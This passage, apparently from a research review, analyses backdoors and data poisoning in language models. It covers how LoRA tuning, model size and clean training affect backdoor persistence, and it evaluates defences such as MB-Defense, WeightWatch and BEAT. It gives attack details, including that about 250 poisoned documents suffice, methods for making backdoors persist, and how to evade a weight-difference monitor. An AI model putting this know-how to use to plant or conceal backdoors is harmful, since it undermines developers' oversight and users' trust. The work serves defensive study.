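The penalty works as intended only if $U$ and $V$ contain just the leading singular vectors. If $U$ and $V$ contain all the singular vectors and $W$ is square, multiplying by them is a rotation, which leaves the sums of squares unchanged. The penalty then equals $\lambda(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2)$, which is ordinary weight decay and penalises all directions equally. The paper doesn't specify how many vectors it uses.

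The rescaling may not reach the threshold either. In the worked example, it would set $s$ to 20, half the value needed. Luong and Chen assume that the first two steps bring the effective clean alignment close to 1. In their linear model, this would require nearly all clean inputs with the same label to point in the same direction.

RoRA still worked well on most tasks. In BERT and RoBERTa, it left an ASR between 1% and 17% on SST-2 and CR, with clean accuracy no more than a point below LoRA's. On CoLA, the ASR was about 5% with the word trigger, but 60% in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa with the sentence trigger. If the inserted sentence makes the text ungrammatical, part of that higher ASR isn't caused by the backdoor.

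The table gives the LLaMA results. Each cell shows the ASR, with accuracy on clean inputs in brackets, both in percent.

| User's data and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, word | 33.7 (92.2) | 100 (95.9) | 2.3 (93.7) |
| SST-2, sentence | 14.2 (94.0) | 100 (96.1) | 11.9 (94.3) |
| CR, word | 99.6 (91.9) | 100 (92.4) | 4.4 (92.8) |
| CR, sentence | 90.2 (93.0) | 100 (92.4) | 10.2 (92.1) |
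| CoLA, word | 100 (85.0) | 100 (84.9) | 30.2 (82.3) |

RoRA's updates have the same low rank as LoRA's, so a low-rank update can suppress these backdoors. This is the best evidence for the paper's main claim. Most of the gain seems to come from random switching-off. With the sentence trigger on SST-2, that step alone cut LLaMA's attack success rate to 12.8%, while the penalty alone left it at 98.4%.

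The size of the improvement is less certain. Luong and Chen took the figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA from Zhao, Gan and colleagues, and reported the best of several runs for RoRA. A real user couldn't pick the best run, because measuring the ASR requires knowing the trigger. The user would have the same problem choosing settings. LLaMA's ASR rose to 54% when the rate of switching off was 5% instead of 10%, and tests on clean data would not have revealed the increase.

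Combining RoRA with the three LoRA variants also did not reliably remove the backdoor from LLaMA. With the sentence trigger, the attack success rate stayed between 69% and 94% in four of the six combinations of variant and dataset.

### From classifiers to instruction tuning

The LLaMA results are only weak evidence about what happens when someone instruction-tunes a poisoned base model with LoRA. In these experiments, the attacker released a finished classifier, and the user trained it on a related task with the same two labels. Instruction tuning changes a base model's behaviour on almost every prompt, so even LoRA may have to change the model more than it did in these experiments.

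The threshold also covers only one decision between two labels, whereas a single changed token is enough to spoil an exact command.

The closest direct test on generative models used fingerprints, which are hidden responses that a model's owner plants to prove ownership later. A fingerprint works like a backdoor with a harmless target. In *FPEdit*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) planted ten short trigger-and-answer pairs in each of four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, three of which (LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-J) are base models. They then trained the models for three passes on instruction datasets of 15,000 to 52,000 examples, and report that 94% to 100% of the fingerprints survived both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

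Retention was so high that the two kinds of tuning could hardly differ. The result does show that full fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can leave planted answers intact, so they can persist without partial tuning. However, the test was easy because the prompt contained only the trigger, and the model only had to begin its reply with a short answer such as a name.

How Wang, Liu and colleagues planted the fingerprints may also explain why LoRA had no visible advantage. FPEdit solves nearly the same least-squares problem as BadEdit, but restricts the change $\Delta$ to directions that ordinary text doesn't use, so $\Delta K_0 = 0$ for the keys $K_0$ of ordinary text. For the same reason as with BadEdit, plain gradient steps on ordinary text then leave the edit itself in place, even when the user trains every weight.

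Fingerprints planted by training survived less consistently. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) covers 11 models and 51 versions fine-tuned from them, and reports that large changes to the weights make a fingerprint more likely to disappear. This fits the idea that survival depends on how much the user's training changes the weights.

LoRA can remove a generated behaviour if the training is forceful enough. Pirate training, mostly with LoRA, did so in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also reports a removal method for generative models that works with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. But the BadMoE backdoor in Mixtral largely survived LoRA training on ordinary instructions.

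None of these studies isolates the effect of LoRA on a malicious behaviour planted in a base model. To do that, researchers would have to instruction-tune copies of one poisoned model on the same data, some with LoRA and some with full fine-tuning, and compare them at equal performance on clean tasks. If clean performance differed, a higher ASR after LoRA could just mean that the model learned less from LoRA tuning.

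Even when LoRA suppresses a backdoor, the fix is easy to undo. Developers often store the update as a separate file, called an adapter, and load it on top of the original model. Anyone who removes the adapter, or replaces it with one for another task, is running the attacker's weights again.

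## Whether larger models are easier to poison and slower to forget

A larger model might need less poison to learn a backdoor and might keep it longer during clean training. The evidence on the first point is fairly good because several groups have deliberately varied model size. The evidence on the second comes mostly from studies that tried a few sizes while testing something else.

### A near-constant number of documents

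Researchers used to measure poison in pretraining data as a share of the text, as Zhang and colleagues did when they poisoned 0.1% of it. Developers train larger models on more text, so the same share means more poison. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether the share matters or only the number of poisoned documents.

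They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio an earlier scaling study found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

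Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. In the test, each model continued 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50, the text was visibly garbled. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

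The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. Their total, the 420,000 tokens mentioned earlier, was 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion. The attack worked equally well even though the share fell by a factor of about 22. If it had required 0.1% of the larger dataset, an attacker would have had to place about 155,000 such documents instead of 250.

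The backdoors also appeared at similar stages of training. Halfway through its run, a large model has read far more clean text than a small one, but about the same number of poisoned documents. With 500 poisoned documents, the ranges for all the runs overlapped throughout training.

Zhang and colleagues' gibberish results fit this count, even though their models had also been through SFT and DPO. At every model size, their backdoor clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' threshold is within that range, between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000.

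### Whether size itself has any effect

Three doses can't show that the minimum is exactly constant. It could be 110 documents at one size and 240 at another. Suppose it grows as $N^k$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. Between the smallest and largest models, $N$ grows about 22-fold while the minimum grows by a factor of at most 2.5, so

$$k < \frac{\log 2.5}{\log 21.7} \approx 0.30.$$

Even at this upper limit, poisoning a trillion-parameter model would take only about 900 documents, if the pattern held that far beyond the tested range. The data are also consistent with the minimum number needed falling as models grow.

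A constant count might also hide two opposite effects. More clean text could dilute the poison, while a larger model could learn more from each poisoned document. To see how the experiment bears on this, suppose the strength of the attack changes with size $N$ and clean tokens $D$ as

$$a\log N + b\log D.$$

In the main runs $D = 20N$, so the change with size is $(a+b)\log N$, and the flat result shows only that $a$ and $b$ roughly cancel. The additional runs varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed size, and this again made little difference. That suggests $b$ is close to zero, in which case $a$ must be close to zero too.

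Two settings allow a nearly direct comparison of model sizes. The 600-million-parameter model with double the text saw about 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half the text saw about 20 billion. The attack worked about equally well in both, although one model was more than three times as large. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to poison if extra clean text weakens the attack even slightly. Any such effect appears small in their own runs, at least for the gibberish attack at these model sizes.

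The claim that attacks become easier as models grow is better supported in a practical sense, because a developer who collects more text gives an attacker more places to put 250 documents.

### Language switching and fine-tuning

Gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia to switch from English to German after a trigger. Each poisoned sample was an ordinary 2,048-token passage in which they inserted the trigger and translated the next 300 tokens into German. Over 300 training steps, they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

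The attack required more poisoned samples when they made up 50% of a batch than when they made up 10%. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates containing poison, which would make 500 samples in one batch less effective than 500 spread over many. An attacker who plants documents on the web would rarely get that many into one batch.

Four fully poisoned batches were enough to poison Pythia from each of three points in its pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches, with the same low learning rate each time. A model already trained on four times as much clean text is therefore not noticeably harder to poison.

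The count mattered most in fine-tuning as well. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch languages on more than 80% of triggered questions after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. For harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they fitted the formula

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for an ASR of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and 34 when $n$ is 100,000. Other formulas might fit the same points, so these numbers are only a guide to how weak the dependence is.

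None of these additional experiments compares model sizes. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn harmful compliance, but OpenAI does not publish the model's size or how its fine-tuning service works.

### Earlier evidence from instruction tuning

The idea that larger models are easier to poison goes back at least to *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), in which Wan, Wallace and colleagues poisoned the instruction data for T5, an encoder-decoder, at sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They wanted the model to judge any text mentioning a certain name as positive. In the stronger version of the attack, they included 100 negative texts containing the name, labelled as positive, among about 5,000 training examples.

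The tests used 13 classification tasks that were absent from training. The smallest model misjudged about 40% of negative texts containing the name, while the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all of them. The larger models also needed fewer passes over the data to reach the same error rate. The two larger models can't be ranked by their final error rates, because both were near the maximum.

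A second attack gave the opposite result. It trained models across dozens of tasks to answer any request that mentioned the name by repeating the name, but the poisoned models often produced only a character or two. When the name appeared, average scores fell by 36.9 points in the 770-million-parameter model and by 25.0 points in the 11-billion-parameter model.

That gap may partly be noise. With poison spread over 18 tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across training runs, although with 36 tasks it stayed between 42.9 and 46.0. Still, the two attacks showed opposite trends in the same model family, so even at the planting stage the effect of size seems to depend on the behaviour.

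Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, criticised this evidence for covering only three model sizes and lacking statistical analysis. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One dataset taught the models to comply with harmful requests, and another taught hostility towards a politician. Only the third dataset contained a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

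They scored each model's answers from 0 to 1, subtracted its score from before fine-tuning, and estimated how the difference changed with the logarithm of model size. The table gives the results after five passes over the data. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

| Poisoned behaviour | Coefficient (standard error) | p-value | Added score for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.15 |
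| Political hostility | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Insecure code after a trigger | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | 0.06 |

The trend is weakest for the backdoor, where it is not statistically significant. It becomes significant after most passes without the Gemma 2 series, in which larger models were less affected by the other two datasets. But Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results, and with only eight series, dropping the one that runs against the trend is a large change. They suggest that the exception may be due to Google's use of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, or to the smallest Gemma 2 being unusually vulnerable.

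The scores also depend on ability, because an answer to a harmful request scores higher if it is specific and convincing. When both have stopped refusing, a large model can therefore outscore a small one. Subtracting each model's score from before fine-tuning doesn't correct for this, because a model that refuses scores low whatever its ability. Souly and colleagues chose language switching partly to avoid this problem, since any reasonably trained model can write some German.

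The results of the two larger studies differ less than their headlines suggest. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models were modestly more susceptible to poisoning, with the smallest increase for the backdoor, while Souly and colleagues found no clear increase. Neither study found that larger models are harder to poison in proportion to the extra text they are trained on.

### What clean training did to Pythia and GPT-3.5

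Souly and colleagues also continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps after planting the language switch. The ASR started near 100% in every case and fell slowly. In one test, near the end of the original training schedule, the decline was roughly logarithmic, which means that each additional clean step helps less. Going from 100 to 200 steps removes about as many percentage points as going from 500 to 1,000.

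Souly and colleagues found that how fast the attack success rate fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data, although every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first. One backdoor weakened faster than another at the start but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A study that measures persistence at a single point could therefore rank either backdoor as more persistent, depending on when it measures. Souly and colleagues tested only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind lasts longest.

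Training on German questions with English answers, which was meant to imitate safety training, nearly eliminated Pythia's language switch. It worked with or without a prior round of LoRA instruction tuning on Alpaca. GPT-3.5-turbo had learned the switch from 90 or 180 poisoned examples, and training it on about 100 such questions lowered the attack success rate to below 30%, but not to zero.

Comparing these two models can't establish a size trend, because Pythia learned the behaviour during pretraining, GPT-3.5-turbo learned it during fine-tuning, and the amounts of clean training differed. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains only a small number of added weights, which could make backdoors introduced through it easier to undo, regardless of the underlying model's size.

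### Trends in forgetting point in different directions

*Sleeper Agents* is the usual source for the claim that larger models keep backdoors longer. Bowen and colleagues combined that finding with their own results to warn that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow. Other studies do not consistently show that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models. In the table, figures run from the smallest model to the largest and give the attack success rate (ASR) after the first round of clean training unless stated otherwise.

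| Backdoor and study | Model sizes | Result after clean training | Larger models forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, *Sleeper Agents* | Several Claude models | Survived best in the largest | Less |
| Prompt repetition, Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Beat a handwritten request only in models above 604 million | Possibly less |
| Unoptimised trigger, Cui and colleagues | 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion | 70%, 4%, 0% | More |
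| Loss-optimised trigger, Cui and colleagues | Same models | 91%, 77%, 4% | More |
| BadEdit, Cui and colleagues | Same models | 48%, 53%, 54% | Less |
| P-Trojan, Cui and colleagues | Same models | 100% in all three | No difference |
| Ordinary agent backdoor, Zhan and colleagues | 3, 7 and 30 billion | 8%, 20%, 7% | No clear trend |
| PersistBD, Zhan and colleagues | Same models | 21%, 74%, 37% | No clear trend |
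| Product preferences, Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 40%, 28%, 25%, 4%, 14% of the initial shift | More |

The four rows from Cui and colleagues are the most useful because the three models and the clean data are the same in each. Changing only the planting method reverses the apparent effect of model size. For the loss-optimised trigger, the trend disappeared after the second round of clean training, when the figures for the three models were 15%, 29% and 17%. So it makes little sense to describe slow or fast forgetting as a fixed property of large models.

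The Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents* doesn't confirm the original trend either. Pirate training eliminated the insult from all three 70-billion-parameter models but not from either of the 8-billion-parameter ones. The larger and smaller models also differed in the attacker's training, so this is weak evidence for the opposite trend. Zhang and colleagues cite another study, on reinforcement learning from human feedback, that found no clear link between size and vulnerability to poisoning.

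Zhang and colleagues measured prompt repetition only after SFT and DPO, so a low score in the smallest model could mean either that it forgot the behaviour or that it never learned to copy long prompts. They found no clear effect of size for their other three behaviours.

### Why the trends conflict

Larger models learn more from each example, which many researchers give as the reason they are easier to poison. Wan and colleagues observed that, in some settings, larger models overwrite what they already know more quickly. They treated this as a weakness because poison can replace good behaviour, but clean training could replace a backdoor just as quickly. Faster learning therefore doesn't imply that larger models forget a backdoor more slowly, and they could well forget it faster.

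Larger models could also plausibly forget a backdoor more slowly. Their extra weights give them more room to store different behaviours separately, so clean training may disturb the backdoor less. Which of these effects is larger probably depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor and how closely the clean task resembles it.

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, which came to about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 14 for the largest. Their large models were therefore much further from fully trained than their small ones, and they suggest this may explain the lack of clear trends. Souly and colleagues kept the ratio fixed, so their larger models trained on more text. Both choices are reasonable, but neither study varied model size alone.

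**Learning rate.** Since an Adam step changes each weight by at most about the learning rate $\eta$, the output $y$ of a unit with $k$ inputs $x_i$ can change by up to

$$|\Delta y| \le \eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} |x_i|.$$

For inputs of similar size, this limit grows in proportion to $k$. A layer with 8,192 inputs can change its output four times as much in one step as a layer with 2,048 inputs, so at the same learning rate, a wider model may both learn and lose poison faster. Developers usually lower the rate for larger models, but Bowen and colleagues used a single rate for models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained with a form of LoRA, for which the calculation is different, but a single rate may still not suit every width equally.

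When Souly and colleagues raised the learning-rate setting for GPT-3.5-turbo 16-fold, the number of poisoned examples needed for an attack success rate above 80% fell from 90 to 20. If the number needed had differed that much between their smallest and largest pretrained models, their pretraining runs would have shown it.

The 30-billion-parameter agent model is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, about as many as the smallest model in the study. The ordinary backdoors in these two models ended at 7% and 8%, but this may be a coincidence, since those planted with PersistBD ended at 37% and 21%. The 30-billion-parameter model is also from a newer generation than the other two and was pretrained differently. Model family and trigger length also varied in Cui and colleagues' test.

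A backdoor can be stronger in one model than in another even when both have nearly the same attack success rate (ASR) at release, and this difference can later look like an effect of model size. Suppose the log-odds of the attacker's answer are 5 in a small model and 9 in a large one, and clean training lowers both by 6. The probability of that answer starts above 99% in both models but falls to about 27% in the small one and 95% in the large one.

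| Model | Probability at release | Probability after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 99.3% | 27% |
| Large | 99.99% | 95% |

A test with 100 prompts would probably show no difference between the large and small models at release and a huge difference after clean training. The large model would seem to forget more slowly, but only because the attacker had planted a stronger backdoor in it. Clean training would have had the same effect on both models.

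The opposite can happen when the larger models start with weaker backdoors, as they did with Cui and colleagues' unoptimised trigger.

Zhan and colleagues measured such differences in the ordinary agent backdoors.

| Model | Strength at release | Compatibility with clean training | ASR after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

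The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest and most compatible backdoor, and it retained more of it than the other two models did. All three models ranked in the same order by success rate as by compatibility. Three models are too few to establish a rule, though, and the rankings no longer matched after PersistBD.

Almost any model can write gibberish, but small models may lack the skill to copy a long prompt or issue an exact command. If attacks that target these harder behaviours succeed more often on larger models, the reason may be that larger models are better at the behaviour, not that they link the trigger to it more strongly.

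### An experiment that would isolate size

The Pythia models would be a good starting point. Their developers trained a range of sizes on the same text in the same order, and published the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimiser states. Researchers could resume training at the same point for, say, five sizes and plant the same backdoor in each. Language switching would suit the first test because even fairly small models can do it, and a later test could use a behaviour that requires more skill.

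The experiment would need two versions. In the first, every model would train on the same poisoned examples, as would happen if an attacker published poisoned text. The result would combine any effect of size on learning the backdoor with any effect on forgetting it. In the second, researchers would train each model until its backdoor loss on unseen prompts reached the same value. Matching only the attack success rate would not ensure that the backdoors were equally strong. If larger models still forgot more slowly when the backdoors started at equal strength, size would be a much better explanation than it is now.

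Clean instruction tuning would then use the same examples in the same order for every model. The researchers would choose each size's learning rate by performance on clean tasks, then repeat the test at a higher and a lower rate. Otherwise, if the rate were too low for the large models, they would appear to forget slowly. The researchers would also need unpoisoned copies at each size, to measure how often the trigger produces the target behaviour without poisoning, and several planting runs, since single runs can differ widely.

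Researchers should record the backdoor loss throughout clean training as well as the attack success rate at the end, because the curves for different models can cross. They should also compare the models at equal improvement on the clean task, as well as after equal numbers of steps. A large model may learn the instructions in half the time, and a developer who stops training once performance levels off would then give it less clean training.

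If all the models were trained on the same number of tokens, the larger ones would be less fully trained, as in Zhang and colleagues' study. Researchers could partly address this by using Pythia's checkpoints to repeat the comparison at points where the models have been trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. If both comparisons showed the same trend, the amount of pretraining probably wouldn't be the cause.

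Such runs take little compute. Each Pythia batch contains about 2.1 million tokens, so by the $6ND$ rule, training the 6.9-billion-parameter model for 300 steps takes about $2.6\times10^{19}$ operations, roughly a thousandth of the compute needed to pretrain a 13-billion-parameter model. However, the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters, and a trend among these models might not continue to the trillion-parameter models that companies now use in products.

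## Removing or detecting an inherited backdoor during tuning

A developer who downloads a poisoned model has the weights and some clean data but doesn't know the trigger. As with RoRA, the developer therefore can't use the attack success rate (ASR) to check a defence or choose its settings. Researchers who test defences know the trigger, so their published results are probably better than a developer would get.

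### Planting a second backdoor and breaking both

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose that developers plant their own backdoors, with triggers they know and can train against directly. If the model handles the attacker's trigger in a similar way, the same training should also break the attacker's backdoor.

Their method, MB-Defense, has two stages. The developer picks four rare tokens, pairs each with a fixed string of random words, and inserts each pair into 1% of the instruction-tuning data. After training on this data, the developer takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and makes a copy of each one with each defensive trigger. The second round of training minimises

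$$-\log\pi(y\mid x) \;-\; \lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d\mid x_d)}\right),$$

where $x_d$ is the instruction with a defensive trigger, $y$ the correct answer and $y_d$ the random words. The first term maintains normal performance, and the second favours the correct answer when the trigger is present.

The printed formula probably omits a logarithm. If $r$ is the ratio in brackets, the second term pushes $\log r$ upwards with a gradient of size $\lambda r(1-\sigma(r))$. This is almost zero when $r$ is tiny, which is when the model most strongly prefers the random words. With $\log r$ inside $\sigma$, as in DPO, the gradient would be close to $\lambda$ for tiny $r$.

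In the tests, an attacker had poisoned 20% of the Alpaca dataset to make the model either insult users or refuse to answer. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, %) for insults with no defence, after plain fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples, and with MB-Defense.

| Attacker's trigger | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5 / 80.3 / 0.9 | 48.6 / 30.7 / 0.5 |
| Sentence structure | 96.3 / 94.5 / 0.0 | 87.6 / 79.8 / 0.0 |
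| Inserted sentence | 96.3 / 91.3 / 0.5 | 82.1 / 69.3 / 0.0 |
| Rewriting in GPT-4o's style | 83.5 / 1.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 7.3 / 0.0 |

The attack success rate with MB-Defense never exceeded 3.7%, including in tests of the refusal backdoors and of two smaller models, with 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Plain fine-tuning is a weak comparison because it used few examples and a learning rate of 0.000005. A full round of instruction tuning might have done better.

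MB-Defense made the models less capable. Qwen3-8B answered 90.4% of 218 test instructions correctly after tuning on clean data, but only 77% to 81% in seven of the eight tests with the defence. Llama 2 7B's score fell from 57.8% to between 48% and 55%.

In these tests, the attacker's examples and the defensive triggers were in the same training set, so the model learned both at once rather than inheriting a backdoor. With a poisoned base model, the attacker's training ends before the developer's begins, and a new backdoor may not merge with the old one. When Huang and colleagues added a second backdoor to agents, the old trigger seldom set off the new behaviour. Kim and Lee also used only ordinary backdoors, not ones built to persist.

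To check for merging, they measured how each trigger shifted the last layer's vector at the end of the prompt. For insult backdoors, an average of 25% of the squared length of one side's shifts (attacker or defender) lay along the other side's two main directions. For refusal backdoors, the average was 37%. Random directions would give 0.1% or less. However, part of this overlap may arise whenever a prompt contains something odd. For the rare-token insult backdoor, a harmless made-up token overlapped with the attacker's trigger slightly more than the defensive triggers did. When the attacker's trigger was a sentence structure or a style, the defensive triggers overlapped with it more than harmless rewriting did.

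The defence also depends heavily on its settings. In Qwen3-1.7B, four defensive triggers kept the ASR for insults at or below 0.5%, but with six it was between 39% and 97%. For the rare token it reached 79%, compared with 7% without any defence. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to give a special response to anything unusual. A developer might notice that accuracy on clean instructions had fallen from about 77% to 65% without realising that the defence had strengthened the attacker's backdoor.

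### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

Zhu and colleagues looked for a way to make ordinary fine-tuning disturb a backdoor more. In their image classifiers, the poisoned model already fitted the clean images well, so the gradients were tiny and plain fine-tuning barely changed the weights. Their method, FT-SAM, applies sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to the clean loss. For weight $w_i$ with clean gradient $g_i$, the trial move is

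$$\epsilon_i = \rho\,\frac{w_i^2\,g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 g_j^2}}.$$

With equal gradients, a weight of 1 moves 100 times as far as a weight of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues chose this rule because the neurons that reacted most to the trigger tended to have large weights.

The tests of FT-SAM used 5% of the clean training images. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) over ten attacks was 95.7% before any defence, 38.8% after plain fine-tuning and 2.5% after FT-SAM, while accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, with eight attacks, the corresponding ASRs were 89.6%, 41.8% and 1.2%, but accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.2%. The attacks were mostly designed to make triggers hard to notice, not to survive fine-tuning.

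Zhu and colleagues did not test FT-SAM on language models, and it may help less with a base model, because a base model fits the instruction data poorly at first and the gradients are already large. FT-SAM seems better suited to a developer who continues training a finished chat model on similar data. Attackers can also use sharpness-aware training, as BAD-BOOM does, to prepare a backdoor for large changes in the weights. A defender would then need larger trial moves, which could damage the model's normal abilities.

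### Comparing the weights with an earlier version

If someone has tampered with a public model, the difference between its original and altered weights contains the backdoor. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use this difference to find suspicious prompts. Their method, WeightWatch, lets the developer block a prompt that seems to activate the backdoor, but it doesn't remove the backdoor.

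For two weight matrices in each layer, the developer subtracts the earlier version from the downloaded one and decomposes the result:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{later}} - W_{\text{earlier}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction in which the layer's output changed, and a larger $\sigma_i$ means a larger change. WeightWatch keeps the top 20 directions for each matrix. The developer then runs ordinary conversations through the model and records, for each direction, the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the model's internal activations. A prompt raises an alarm if any token's similarity falls outside this range.

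If ordinary conversations are drawn independently from the same distribution, then after about $n$ of them, a new one has at most a $2/n$ chance of falling outside any given range. With $t$ ranges, the false positive rate is at most about $2t/n$. WeightWatch keeps separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens, for a total of 2,320 in Llama 2 7B, so the bound after 45,000 conversations is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, partly because the method allows a small margin around each range.

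Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors in Llama 2 7B that made the model comply with harmful requests. The attackers had used LoRA, full fine-tuning or poisoned PPO. In eight of the nine configurations, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions. In the ninth, which had several alternative triggers, it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attributed this to the trigger words being common in ordinary conversations, but with rarer words the figure was still only 70%. (The second model was sometimes incoherent, so the comparison isn't exact.)

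WeightWatch doesn't change the weights when used for monitoring, so the only loss of ability comes from blocked prompts. On average, it flagged fewer than 0.4% of MMLU exam questions in each configuration. But in the published procedure, every alarm widens the normal range, so a second use of the same trigger might go undetected unless the developer investigates the first alarm or leaves the range unchanged.

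The method needs an earlier version without the backdoor. A developer who downloaded a stranger's modified copy of Llama has one, but could simply use that original instead. If the original supplier planted the backdoor before releasing anything, developers have no clean version to subtract. An earlier version may also not be public. Kimi K2.5, for example, appears to have no public weights from before its post-training. Comparing the developer's own tuned model with the download doesn't help much either, because the backdoor is in both and largely cancels out.

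Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the downloaded weights without subtracting anything. In two of five PPO models, the method flagged every triggered prompt, but in two others it flagged fewer than 7%, at a false positive rate of about 10%. They suspect that noise left over from the random starting weights hides the backdoor.

None of the backdoors used to test WeightWatch was built to persist, and the paper acknowledges that the method is not robust to an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could reorder the model's hidden dimensions, which leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes it meaningless to subtract one version's weights directly from the other's. The developer would probably notice because the difference between the two versions would be enormous, but would still have to undo the reordering before using WeightWatch.

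### Watching activations and outputs

BEAT, a 2025 method by Yi and colleagues, needs only the model's answers. It appends each incoming prompt to a harmful request and checks whether the model still refuses. If the prompt contains a trigger that unlocks harmful answers, the model should stop refusing. BEAT detects only this kind of backdoor, so it would miss one that makes the model output an insult. It also relies on the model normally refusing harmful requests, so it could not screen a true base model.

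Another approach is to measure, for each prompt, how much the downloaded model's middle-layer activations differ from those of an earlier version, and to flag unusually large differences. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this approach and BEAT on the five PPO models. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that each method flagged, with its approximate false positive rate in brackets.

| Model | WeightWatch (below 2%) | WeightWatch without an earlier version (10%) | Activation difference (2%) | BEAT (2%) | BEAT (10%) |
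|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 6.7 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 63.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 41.2 | 11.5 | 32.0 | 97.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 6.4 | 51.8 | 2.9 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 19.8 | 8.0 | 43.5 |

The original BEAT paper reported better results, but it measured false positives on only 100 short prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan used a broader mix that included attempted jailbreaks and requests such as summarising "the passage above". Appending such a request to a harmful one can also stop the refusal, because the model summarises the harmful text instead of acting on it. Their test is harder and more realistic, although they have a competing method.

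Activation differences failed because safety training also changes how a model processes harmful requests. The method flagged 39% to 85% of harmful requests that contained no trigger. A large difference shows that training changed the model's response to a prompt, but not whether the change was malicious.

Methods that look for clusters in activations need enough triggered prompts to form a cluster, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger may have none. In one of the PPO models, principal component analysis separated triggered prompts when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included ten.

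The activation detector BadActs was tested on P-Trojan, a backdoor built to persist, but it flagged too many clean inputs to be practical for most services. The detector PSIM, which relies on a second model's confidence, is better suited to classifiers than to models that write answers.

### Defences against attacks from other phases

The 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* groups attacks and defences by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. It includes five sets of experiments that pair an attack from one phase with a defence from another, and concludes that such defences rarely work. Success also depends on the model's architecture and on whether it has had safety training. The experiments mostly use base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 4 billion, so the conclusion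 may not hold for much larger models.

A related test shows that a defence can backfire against a kind of attack it wasn't designed for. The test applied three defences meant to protect models from harmful fine-tuning, then planted a backdoor with BadEdit's weight edits. One defence, Vaccine, which uses a form of sharpness-aware training, raised the ASR on film reviews from 21% to 40% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered the ASR on news topics from 40% to 10%, but accuracy also fell, from 32% to 13%.

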